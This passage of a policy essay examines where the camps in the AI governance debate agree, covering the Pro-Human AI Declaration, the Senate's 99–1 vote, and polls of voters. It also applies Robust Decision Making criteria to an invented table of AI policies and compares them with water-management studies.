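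The signatories endorse more than 30 principles, which vary widely in how specific they are. One is that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly", which leaves open who would share what with whom. Others could go into a bill with little rewriting, such as testing chatbots before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts, or criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The most drastic would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The text doesn't specify who would decide when either condition had been met.

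Accelerationists are absent from the declaration, apparently by design. Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that the organisers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, although the signatories now include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. According to Dawn, prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. Rice's signature doesn't mean that the hawks as a camp support the declaration, and the text contains nothing about export controls or competition with China.

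The declaration also contains no principle about discrimination, although biased decisions are central to the ethics advocates' case. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, supported "the spirit" of the declaration but issued a separate statement asking for protections it lacked, including collective bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. The institute also refused to concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable.

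The table compares the declaration with the three lists of proposals described above.

| Measure | Asterisk essay | "No regret" list | Arnold and Toner | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by developers | Yes | Yes, for high-stakes systems | Yes | Honest accounts of capabilities and limits |
| Independent audits or review | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes, for highly autonomous systems |
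| Technical expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Legal liability for harm | No | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence until proven safe | No | Not listed | No | Yes |

Only disclosure appears in all four lists, and the camps may mean different things by it. Liability appears only in the two lists meant to unite people against the AI industry, not in the two meant to reconcile forecasts. Leaving out accelerationists made it possible to include demands they would almost certainly have refused.

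### The 99 to 1 vote

The Senate's 99–1 vote on 1 July 2025 against the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation is a different kind of agreement, about what to reject. The Senate committee's original version linked the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

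Opponents of the moratorium had several reasons. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, argued that it would undermine state laws protecting privacy and children online. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Democrat Maria Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls and deepfakes but also looked forward to a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI. A senator who wanted strict state laws and one who wanted a better national law could both vote to remove the provision, which is close to Sunstein's agreement on a particular result.

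The senators agreed less than the 99–1 count suggests. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that Blackburn had first reached a deal with the Republican Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the voting session. Only Thom Tillis then voted against the amendment, so Cruz must have voted to remove the moratorium he had just been trying to save. The amendment also left open what the states or Congress should do instead. Accelerationists lost the vote but did not change their minds, and that December the White House targeted state AI laws by executive order.

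### Disagreement among safety advocates

Coalitions across camps can make each camp look more united than it is. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* describes "limited strategic clarity" as a key bottleneck for people who work on AI governance out of concern for humanity's long-term future. It refers to a 2021 report by Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy. After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field, he found very little consensus on which goals would even do more good than harm. The veterans disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and about whether people could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with current methods. He suspected that there was less consensus than a few years earlier.

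This is sign uncertainty: not knowing whether a policy helps or harms, because it helps in some scenarios and harms in others. The people Muehlhauser described mostly shared a value, reducing extreme risk, so they disagreed largely about facts and strategy. He made exceptions for a few goals, including some alignment research and greater awareness of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced system is safe.

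Rethink Priorities, a think tank, tried to map these views in October and November 2022. It approached 229 people it considered knowledgeable and received 107 responses. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. It also asked how they planned to manage AI overall, how likely they thought catastrophe was and when they expected transformative AI to arrive. Rethink Priorities shares its summary of the results only on request. Its public page includes the finding that specialists thought they lacked clarity, but not which goals divided them. Both Muehlhauser's report and the survey predate most of the bills and incidents that camps now argue about, and some views have surely changed.

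Nobody has a standing procedure for finding out what the camps agree on, and joint statements currently come from whoever chooses to write and sign them. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy has ways to produce evidence and some early ways to synthesise it, but no way to form scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to run pilots modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

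### Surveys of experts and voters

Surveys can reach people who did not volunteer for a coalition. The Delphi study of European AI policy, *Governing rapid technological change*, drew on 29 experts in mid-2024. In its second round, 80 percent of respondents opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. The strongest agreement was on enforcement, with 84 percent considering it important to give the authorities sufficient resources. Only 58 percent agreed that the EU should proactively regulate the chips, computing power and other infrastructure behind AI, just short of the 60 percent that the researchers required for even a low level of consensus. But only one of the 19 respondents in this round worked in industry, so the opposition to self-regulation came almost entirely from officials, academics and advocacy groups.

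Polls of the American public compare parties, which do not correspond to the four camps. The most informative is the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because its 1,202 respondents read arguments for and against each proposal before answering. Experts from each side of the debate checked the material. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, but larger majorities found the arguments for it convincing. The table gives respondents' final views on AI used for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as hiring or medical care.

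| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government test before use | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| Government audits of systems in use | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 74% | 77% | 76% |

Elsewhere the gap between the parties depends on the question. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favour regulating AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Part of the difference may be that some Republicans want AI regulated but are reluctant to criticise a Republican administration for not having done it.

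Advocacy groups report the highest figures. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, and 80 percent preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that 86 percent, including 83 percent of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would object to an off switch in the abstract, and neither question mentioned possible drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute also tested several descriptions of government oversight, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is closer to what Congress might enact.

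Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully, with little agreement on who should regulate it. In another Fox News poll, in May 2026, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

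People in other countries also care more about safety than about who regulates AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed people in seven countries pairs of regulatory designs and asked them to choose one from each pair. A design that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or war. Respondents also preferred government to private regulation, and international rules to national ones, but those preferences were about a quarter as strong.

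## How is a goal tested against different scenarios?

Endorsements and polls don't show how a goal would work out if AI developed in a way its supporters had not expected. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making to test plans against different possible futures, and planners have used it for water supply, flood risk and defence. When analysts apply this kind of test to AI policy, which policy counts as robust can depend on the standard they choose.

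### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts usually estimate how likely each outcome of a policy is, multiply that by how good or bad the outcome would be, and recommend the policy with the highest total. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, argued that this fails under deep uncertainty, when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how causes lead to effects, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them.

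The camps disagree about whether automated AI research would lead to rapid self-improvement, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much speed to give up for fairness.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause. One example is OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Earlier models had solved 2 percent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to be too hard for AI for at least several years.

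Kolt and his co-authors conclude that governments should be ready to act early on limited evidence, as they do when closing borders at the start of a pandemic, because later action may no longer work. Narayanan and Kapoor start from similar uncertainty but conclude that governments should avoid restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. Deep uncertainty alone therefore favours neither action nor restraint, so one has to compare particular policies.

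### Robust Decision Making

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making run the usual procedure backwards. They start with a policy and search for futures in which it fails.

The people involved in the decision first list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control and their measures of success. Analysts then use a computer model to generate hundreds or thousands of scenarios, each based on different assumptions, and score every policy in each one. Next they look for what the failures have in common. The participants revise the policy to deal with that weakness, and the analysts test it again.

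*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes such a test for a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency adopted a long-range plan to use 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, but it had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate, and the plan failed in about 120 cases. A combination of much less rain, less water seeping into the aquifers and a larger climate effect on imported water than expected caused the failures. If only one or two of these happened, the plan generally did well.

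The agency could then revise the plan. Checking supply against demand every five years, and acting if the gap grew too large, reduced failures to about 30 without changing any of the initial steps. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water reduced them to 25. The agency stopped there because the improvements that would have removed almost all the remaining failures were harder to carry out.

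The search for failures can also test a claim that a policy always performs well. The computer looks for a plausible future in which the policy doesn't, and the claim becomes more credible if it finds none. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios, judged by the value systems of the different parties. This definition includes part of stakeholder robustness, because people with different values must all judge the strategy to be good.

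The water study relied on a working model of the region's supply and demand. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no precise model, so people who test AI policies depend on a few written scenarios and their own judgement. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* nevertheless recommends Robust Decision Making for AI companies' safety policies, because the method does not require companies and regulators to agree on a forecast.

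### Four policies in three scenarios

An invented example shows how such a test works. In scenario N, AI spreads slowly as an ordinary technology. In scenario R, progress is fast and the main danger is rivalry between states. In scenario F, progress is fast and alignment proves hard. Each number in the table is a policy's effect compared with doing nothing, so a negative number means the policy makes things worse.

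| Policy | N: slow spread | R: fast progress, rivalry | F: fast progress, alignment hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: publication duties plus public evaluation capacity | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| O: support for open-weight models | 5 | −2 | −8 |
| L: licences for frontier training | −5 | 1 | 8 |
| V: a verified ability to halt training | −1 | 2 | 6 |

The numbers are made up, but they reflect familiar arguments from the debate. In N, open-weight models increase competition, while licences for training the most capable models protect the companies that already hold them. In F, nobody can recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded, but licences allow a government to stop dangerous training. An ability to halt training, verified so that outsiders can trust it, costs money in N, where nobody needs it, but is useful in the two fast scenarios. Publication duties and public evaluation capacity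 help a little in every scenario.

The most lenient criterion, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, is that a policy should do no harm in any scenario. Of the four policies, only T passes, since every other row contains a negative number. Doing nothing also passes, because its score is 0 by definition.

A cautious government might choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists associate with the statistician Abraham Wald. T's lowest score is 1, V's is −1, L's is −5 and O's is −8, so T ranks first again. Doing nothing ranks second, ahead of V, L and O, even though each of those would do considerable good in at least one scenario.

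Another statistician, L. J. Savage, proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and that of the best available policy. In F the best policy is L, which scores 8, so T, which scores 1, has a regret of 7. In N the best policy is O, which scores 5, so V, which scores −1, has a regret of 6. These are the largest regrets for T and V, so V is the better choice by this criterion.

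Expected value is the average of a policy's scores, weighted by the probability of each scenario:

expected value = p(N) × score in N + p(R) × score in R + p(F) × score in F

If the three scenarios are equally likely, V has the highest expected value, at 2.33.

| Policy | Harm in any scenario? | Worst score | Regret in N, R and F | Largest regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
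| T | No | 1 | 3, 1, 7 | 7 | 1.33 |
| O | Yes | −8 | 0, 4, 16 | 16 | −1.67 |
| L | Yes | −5 | 10, 1, 0 | 10 | 1.33 |
| V | Yes | −1 | 6, 0, 2 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Doing nothing | No | 0 | 5, 2, 8 | 8 | 0 |

T is robust if robust means avoiding harm or having the best worst case, and V is robust if it means keeping regret small, so anyone who calls a policy robust needs to name the criterion. Narayanan and Kapoor would approve of T, but a RAND analyst, who compares a policy with its alternatives, might not call it robust, because it gains only 1 of a possible 8 points in F.

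The criteria also differ in how much people must agree on. To check that a policy does no harm, they only need to agree on whether each score is positive or negative. To find the policy with the best worst case, they must agree on how the scores rank. To compare regret, they must agree on the size of the gaps between scores, and to compare expected value, they must also agree on probabilities.

The table compares each policy with doing nothing, so it doesn't show how bad each scenario would be without a new policy, and this can change which policy has the best worst case. T improves F by 1 point, but F might still be a catastrophe. Suppose that without any new policy F is 20 points worse than N or R. The total outcome in F is then −19 with T, −14 with V and −12 with L. F is now the worst case for every policy, so L has the best worst case. A safety advocate and a sceptic could accept every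 number in the table and both want the best worst case, yet choose different policies because they disagree about how bad F would be.

### What would one have to believe?

Weighting the scenarios equally assumes they are equally likely, which few people in the debate would accept. Each of the four policies is the best choice under some set of probabilities. Someone who gives N an 80 percent chance and the other two scenarios 10 percent each should choose O. Someone who gives N 10 percent, R 20 percent and F 70 percent should choose L. With N at 50 percent, R at 30 and F at 20, T comes out slightly ahead of V.

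RAND's analysts deal with this by asking what a person would have to believe in order to prefer one option to another. V scores 3 points less than T in N, 1 point more in R and 5 points more in F. V therefore has the higher expected value whenever 3 × p(N) is less than p(R) + 5 × p(F). Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to:

p(N) < p(F) + 0.25

So V beats T unless slow progress is at least 25 percentage points more likely than fast progress with hard alignment. Two people can use this result without agreeing on a forecast. Each only has to judge whether the difference is that large, and if they reach the same answer, their other disagreements about the forecast don't affect the choice between T and V.

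An analyst would also try to repair V, as the water agency repaired its plan. V fails only in N, by 1 point, and T gains 2 points there. If the effects add up, adopting both policies yields 1, 3 and 7. The pair does no harm in any scenario, its worst case is as good as T's, and its largest regret is 4 compared with the policies already listed. Real effects may not add up, and a government may have the money or the votes for only one of the two.

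### Open models and restricted access

O and L are clear cases of sign uncertainty because each does a lot of good in one scenario and a lot of harm in another. This is worse than not knowing the size of a benefit, since putting more effort into the policy may only increase the harm. V's sign also changes, but it can do only a little harm.

The scores for O and L follow Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect the two policies to have opposite effects because controlling a superintelligence would require concentrating power over AI, while defending against people who misuse AI requires spreading it. They reject compromise because the policies would cancel out, as the table shows. If a government adopted both at half strength, and the effects added up, the result would be 0 in N, −0.5 in R and 0 in F.

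But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would work even if AI became dangerous. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training a model of a given capability keeps falling. If most products relied on a few permitted models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And only researchers inside a few companies would have the close access that safety research requires.

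In a later essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones. They favour resilience instead, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

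If they are right about enforcement, L deserves much less than 8 in F. A lower score for L would also reduce T's largest regret, which is 7 only because L does so well in F. If L scored below 7 there, T's largest regret would fall below 6, and T would replace V as the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Removing L from the list would have the same effect. The regret criterion therefore depends on which alternatives people consider and how effective they think those alternatives are, including alternatives they would never choose.

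Narayanan and Kapoor's willingness to change policy on open models may also be less useful than they suggest. A government could stop supporting new releases if AI became more dangerous, but it could not take back models people had already downloaded. The water agency's five-year reviews worked because the agency could still correct its plan when a shortage appeared.

### Export controls and Plans A to D

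The *AI 2027* side has published its own qualitative test. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh considers how American policies would fare under four plans for developing AGI. Most of the project's employees tentatively agree with his views.

| Plan | How AGI is developed |
|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down, and each can verify that the other is not training models beyond the agreement. |
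| B | Without a strong agreement, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and then uses that time for alignment research. |
| C | Companies race with limited government involvement, and the leaders are concerned enough about alignment to slow down later. |
| D | Companies race, and the leading one is not concerned about alignment. |

Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest and the least likely, and he considers C or D most likely. Many proposals that look good at first, notably export controls on advanced chips, become confusing when he traces their effects through these plans.

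In Plan B, export controls help by denying China computing power. But they also encourage smuggling, and hidden chips would make the agreement in Plan A harder to verify. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make later controls less effective. They could make a deal more or less likely. If the United States wants a deal and China is reluctant, a larger American lead may persuade China to negotiate. If both already lean towards a deal, making the race safer for the United States gives it less reason to sign. Even members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether chip controls do more good than harm. Marsh is more positive about controls on chipmaking equipment, and about allowing exports of chips with built-in verification.

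Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, call export controls a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. They also claim that rival states can match the most advanced American models within months. If so, Plan B's lead of at least a year may be out of reach with or without export controls, which is a different problem for Marsh's framework. Two otherwise opposed groups doubt the benefits of a policy that national-security hawks rely on and treat as a central demand.

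Marsh finds sign uncertainty in several other proposals. Highly secure data centres would prevent rivals from stealing models, but they would make it easier for a company to hide rapid progress. A company that no longer fears theft also has more reason to push ahead. Preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres might strengthen the American position or provoke an attack.

He is more confident about two priorities: making the government better informed about AGI and preparing to coordinate with other countries. For the first, he proposes a temporary joint committee of Congress with the power to summon company leaders, and more technical experts in the executive branch. For the second, he proposes a registry of AI chips and a tested way to convert data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones, which resembles V. He admits that even hiring experts could make bad regulation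 or a concentration of executive power more likely, but he considers this a minor risk.

Marsh's test leaves out scenario N, since every plan assumes that someone is about to build AGI. In N, a temporary committee would cost little, but requiring every new data centre to be ready for conversion, which he suggests as a later step, would cost more and might achieve nothing. His priorities may therefore be robust across fast futures but not across all futures.

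His plans also differ from RAND's scenarios because they partly depend on what governments decide. RAND's analysts treat uncertainties as factors outside the decision-maker's control, as rainfall was for the water agency. But Marsh wants policies that make Plan A more likely, so scoring each policy within each plan would miss much of what matters to him. A policy could improve the outcome under all four plans and still do harm overall by making the worst plan more likely. Export controls might do something like this if they improved the American position in Plan B but destroyed the chance of Plan A.

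### Who chooses the scenarios and the scores?

In 1893, for the world's fair in Chicago, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmission, and another thought that three hours would be a long day's work. Lempert and colleagues use these predictions to argue that a varied collection of forecasts may well contain something important about the real future, although nobody can tell in advance which forecast will contain it. They think their method's main weakness is too narrow a set of scenarios, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one.

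A table with three columns is very narrow by that standard, and small changes to the columns alter the results. Without F, T would have the smallest maximum regret, at 3 compared with 6 for V. If a new scenario had disclosure helping a rival state catch up, and T scored −1 there, none of the four policies would pass the no-harm test. Splitting one scenario into two can also change the ranking, even when nobody has learned anything new about AI. If N became two scenarios, one with heavy job losses and one without, and each policy kept its N score in both, the equal-weight averages of T and V would both be 1.5, and V would lose its lead.

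Lempert (2020) lists several ways scenarios chosen by experts go wrong, including bias, surprise and failure to find the few scenarios that matter for the decision. He prefers scenarios that emerge from the analysis. In the water study, a statistical search through the 200 cases found the damaging combination of conditions, so no expert had to think of it beforehand. AI policy has no model to search, so it still depends on experts' imagination. *The coordination gap* proposes that an independent panel with rotating members maintain a public library of AI scenarios, so that neither companies nor regulators control the list. One of its examples is a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which doesn't fit neatly into N, R or F.

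Scores are as open to dispute as scenarios. When Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model thousands of times, varying 17 assumptions, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of those assumptions. According to Lempert and colleagues, the two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and almost any other assumption about Congress would have reversed their conclusion.

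Scores for AI policies rest on the same kind of assumptions, usually unwritten. V's score of −1 in N is based on the assumption that governments would not misuse an ability to halt training. An accelerationist who expected governments to use it against ordinary products might give V −3 in N. V's maximum regret would then be 8, and T would have the lowest maximum.

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and working out solutions with the participants. In a table like this one, each camp could fill in its own scores, and an analyst could look for the cells that change the outcome. If the accelerationist's −3 were the only difference that affected the outcome, the two sides could stop arguing about when superintelligence will arrive and discuss what would prevent a government from halting training without good reason.

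## What happened where both kinds of robustness were measured?

Water planners have simulated the same policies under many futures and recorded how each affected party fares. A plan that works for one farmer or city in most futures can fail a neighbour in most of them. Changing the standard of success can also change who appears better protected. None of the studies counts how often stakeholder robustness and scenario robustness occur together, and most infer from simulated results whether a party would accept a policy.

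### Agreeing on decisions instead of assumptions

Most policy analysis requires the parties to agree on a forecast before they compare options. The World Bank working paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) argues that this leads to deadlock when the forecast is disputed, because people push for assumptions that favour the option they already want.

Their example is a system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes, at a cost of about $20 billion. If analysts discount future benefits at 7 percent a year, the system's benefits are worth $1.3 billion, and at 3 percent they are worth $6 billion. If climate change and sinking land made such floods five times as frequent, the benefits would rise to $2.4 billion and $23 billion, respectively. A fuller estimate of the damage from each flood raises them again, to $4.8 billion and $46 billion. The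 benefits therefore exceed the cost under only some of these assumptions, and the choice of discount rate is partly an ethical one that further research can't settle.

Kalra and her co-authors would reverse the order. Analysts test every option under each party's assumptions, and the parties then look for an option they can all accept. In a hypothetical case, a local government manages a forest that affects floods and irrigation downstream. One of four experts expects the future to resemble the past. The second and third both expect more demand for timber, but the second expects more rain and the third expects less. The fourth expects less rain and demand for new forest. Plan 1 is the best of three plans if the first expert is right, but it scores −2 in the wetter future, where the best plan scores 3, so its regret there is 5. Plans 2 and 3 never have a regret above 1. The experts can choose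 either of them without settling the argument about rain, although the first expert has to give up Plan 1.

The two kinds of robustness coincide in this example because each of the four experts represents one scenario and all of them measure success by the plan's net present value. If one expert cared mainly about wildlife, a plan that did well financially in all four futures might still be unacceptable to that expert. For disputes about values, Kalra and colleagues recommend keeping the measures separate, for instance by counting lives saved without putting a price on them. In Paris, a green belt, a public transport subsidy and flood zoning each did well on some of five measures and badly on others. The green belt made housing less affordable, so it might become acceptable only alongside policies to reduce building costs. With separate measures, people can see who loses and what might compensate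 them, but they may still not agree.

The invented table of AI policies can be used in the same way. Of the two people whose forecasts led them to choose O and L, one thinks slow progress is 80 percent likely and the other thinks fast progress with hard alignment is 70 percent likely. Assuming that the effects of T and V are additive, their forecasts give the following expected values.

| Policy | Expects slow progress | Expects hard alignment |
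|---|---|---|
| T: publication duties plus public evaluation capacity | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| O: support for open-weight models | 3.0 | −5.5 |
| L: licences for frontier training | −3.1 | 5.3 |
| V: a verified ability to halt training | 0 | 4.5 |
| T and V together | 1.8 | 5.6 |

T is neither person's first choice, but both prefer it to doing nothing. Adding V to T doesn't change the first person's expected value and raises the second person's considerably. So they could agree on T and V together while still disagreeing about the future, provided they both accept the scores in the original table.

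### Two decisions with real parties

Kalra and colleagues also describe public bodies that used this approach, including the Southern California water agency whose plan RAND tested. They report that the analysis helped the agency win support for its revised plan, even from ratepayers who were dubious about climate change. This is direct evidence that people with different forecasts can accept the same plan, but it is thin, because the paper includes no survey of ratepayers and one of its authors, Robert Lempert, had worked on the agency's analysis. The revised plan still failed in some of the futures tested.

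The other case involved more parties. In 2007 the International Joint Commission, a body of the United States and Canada, set up a board to review the rules for releasing water from Lake Superior. Experts from governments, environmental groups and the boating, shipping and hydroelectric industries specified which lake levels would be unacceptable to each interest, and how long they would have to last. Analysts then varied the climate in a model and recorded when each set of rules produced unacceptable levels. They left the plausibility of those climates until last, so board members who trusted climate models and those who trusted historical records could each apply their own evidence.

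The parties' standards helped to identify the two sets of rules that performed best over a very wide range of climates, and the board focused its recommendation on these. But even these rules failed in some quite plausible climates, so the board also recommended a programme for adjusting the rules as conditions changed.

### A lake seen through several worldviews

Shipping companies and boat owners want different lake levels, but they can agree that the problem is how to manage the lake. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) considers parties who disagree about what the problem is. It uses the lake model, a standard exercise in which a town profits from activities that pollute a lake. Pollution above a certain threshold can damage the lake permanently, but nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies.

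Lempert and Turner handle such a dispute by analysing the problem separately for each worldview, rather than combining everyone's concerns in a single analysis. They take the worldviews from cultural theory, which holds that people's ideas about how to organise society shape which risks they worry about. The separate analyses let someone who thinks nature is fragile and someone who thinks it recovers easily each see how a policy performs under their own worldview.

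*On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021), a commentary on the paper, describes this separation as politically useful. Stakeholders can remain loyal to the groups whose values they share, which Linnerooth-Bayer thinks may even be a prerequisite for a lasting compromise. A safety advocate would probably refuse to negotiate if they first had to adopt an accelerationist's definition of success. *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support* (Stern, 2021) agrees that analysts must deal with stakeholders who lack common concerns or even a common perspective.

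The lake exercise is a demonstration whose worldviews come from a theory about people, so no residents had to live with the result. It can show whether some policy would satisfy several worldviews inside the model, but not whether people who hold those worldviews would accept it.

### North Carolina's neighbouring cities

Raleigh, Durham, Cary and Chapel Hill are close enough to help one another in a drought. In *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts using many-objective optimization*, Trindade, Reed and colleagues (2017) looked for coordinated plans that would trigger action early enough to prevent water shortages and financial trouble. The uncertainties included population growth, longer regional droughts and poor coordination among the cities.

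The conflicts in the title arise because the cities depend on one another. A city may plan to buy water from a neighbour in a drought, but the neighbour may be short of water at the same time. A plan can therefore make one city safer by moving some of the risk to another.

Averages can hide this. *Advancing Regional Water Supply Management and Infrastructure Investment* describes a later study of six utilities in the same region. The researchers compared several definitions of robustness that prioritized the utilities' objectives differently, and found that commonly used definitions could have large, unintended effects on fairness between utilities. Reporting only that a plan was robust for the region would have left out these effects.

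Agreements can also fail after everyone has signed. *Power and Pathways*, by Gold, Reed and colleagues, describes cooperation as a powerful way to make supplies more reliable and utilities' finances more stable, but says it creates new problems in planning and implementation. One is that utilities base their agreements on projections. *Impact of inter-utility agreements on cooperative regional water infrastructure investment*, by Gorelick, Gold and colleagues, warns that partners face supply and financial risks if demand or rainfall departs from those projections. All the partners may have accepted such an agreement only because they shared a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

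Partners may also fail to do what they promised. If one utility doesn't cooperate, robustness may fall severely for the whole region and for individual utilities. Researchers have therefore tried to define "safe operating spaces", which describe how far partners can depart from a plan before it stops meeting their criteria. According to *Evaluating Implementation Uncertainties and Defining Safe Operating Spaces*, little research has examined how such departures affect the robustness of long-term investment plans. A joint commitment by AI companies to slow down would have the same weakness, since its value to each company depends on what the others do.

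### Hundreds of users on the Colorado River

The most detailed results come from western Colorado. In *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues simulated more than 400 individual water users and facilities, along with 65 groups of smaller ones. They varied 14 uncertain factors, including the timing of snowmelt, demand from farms and cities, and the loss of reservoir storage. They ran each of the 1,000 resulting combinations with ten 105-year sequences of river flow, for 10,000 simulations.

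The researchers counted a simulation as a success for a user if shortages of a given size did not occur too often. The user's robustness was the percentage of simulations that succeeded. Because users differ in how much shortage they can tolerate, the researchers repeated the calculation with 100 combinations of shortage size and allowed frequency. They deliberately sampled a wide range of conditions without judging how likely each was, so the percentages are not probabilities.

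One standard allowed a user to be short of at least 10 percent of its demand in no more than 80 percent of years. An irrigator with a fairly old water right met this standard in 16 percent of simulations, while an irrigator with a much newer right met it in 60 percent. Colorado law serves older rights first, but a legal right doesn't help when a stream is dry, and users with old rights on small tributaries can be more exposed to shortages than users with newer rights on the main river.

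Other standards produced different rankings. The table compares four irrigators and a diversion that carries water across the mountains to the state's eastern cities.

| Standard for every user | Most robust to least robust |
|---|---|
| Short by 10% of demand in at most 80% of years | Large right, oldest right, newest right, middle right, diversion |
| Short by 30% of demand in at most 30% of years | Large right, newest right, oldest right, then middle right and diversion (tied) |
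| Short by 80% of demand in at most 10% of years | Large right and oldest right (tied), newest right, diversion, middle right |

The same thing can happen in the invented AI table. If one camp only asks that a policy do no harm, T succeeds in all three scenarios and V in two. If another camp wants an improvement of at least 2 points, T succeeds in one scenario and V in two. The camps could accept every score and still disagree about which policy is more robust.

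A lenient standard can also hide a problem. One stretch of the river is critical for four endangered fish species and has an official minimum flow of 23 cubic metres per second. The river met this minimum at least 90 percent of the time in only about 40 percent of simulations. When Hadjimichael and colleagues required the same flow only 60 to 70 percent of the time, every simulation succeeded, even though the simulated flows were unchanged.

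Users also failed for different reasons. For the irrigator with the middle right, the timing of snowmelt and the flow in wet or dry years mattered most. For the diversion to the cities, the main factor was the cities' demand for water. Under one standard, the diversion almost never succeeded if that demand grew by more than 20 percent. A remedy for early snowmelt might therefore do little for the cities.

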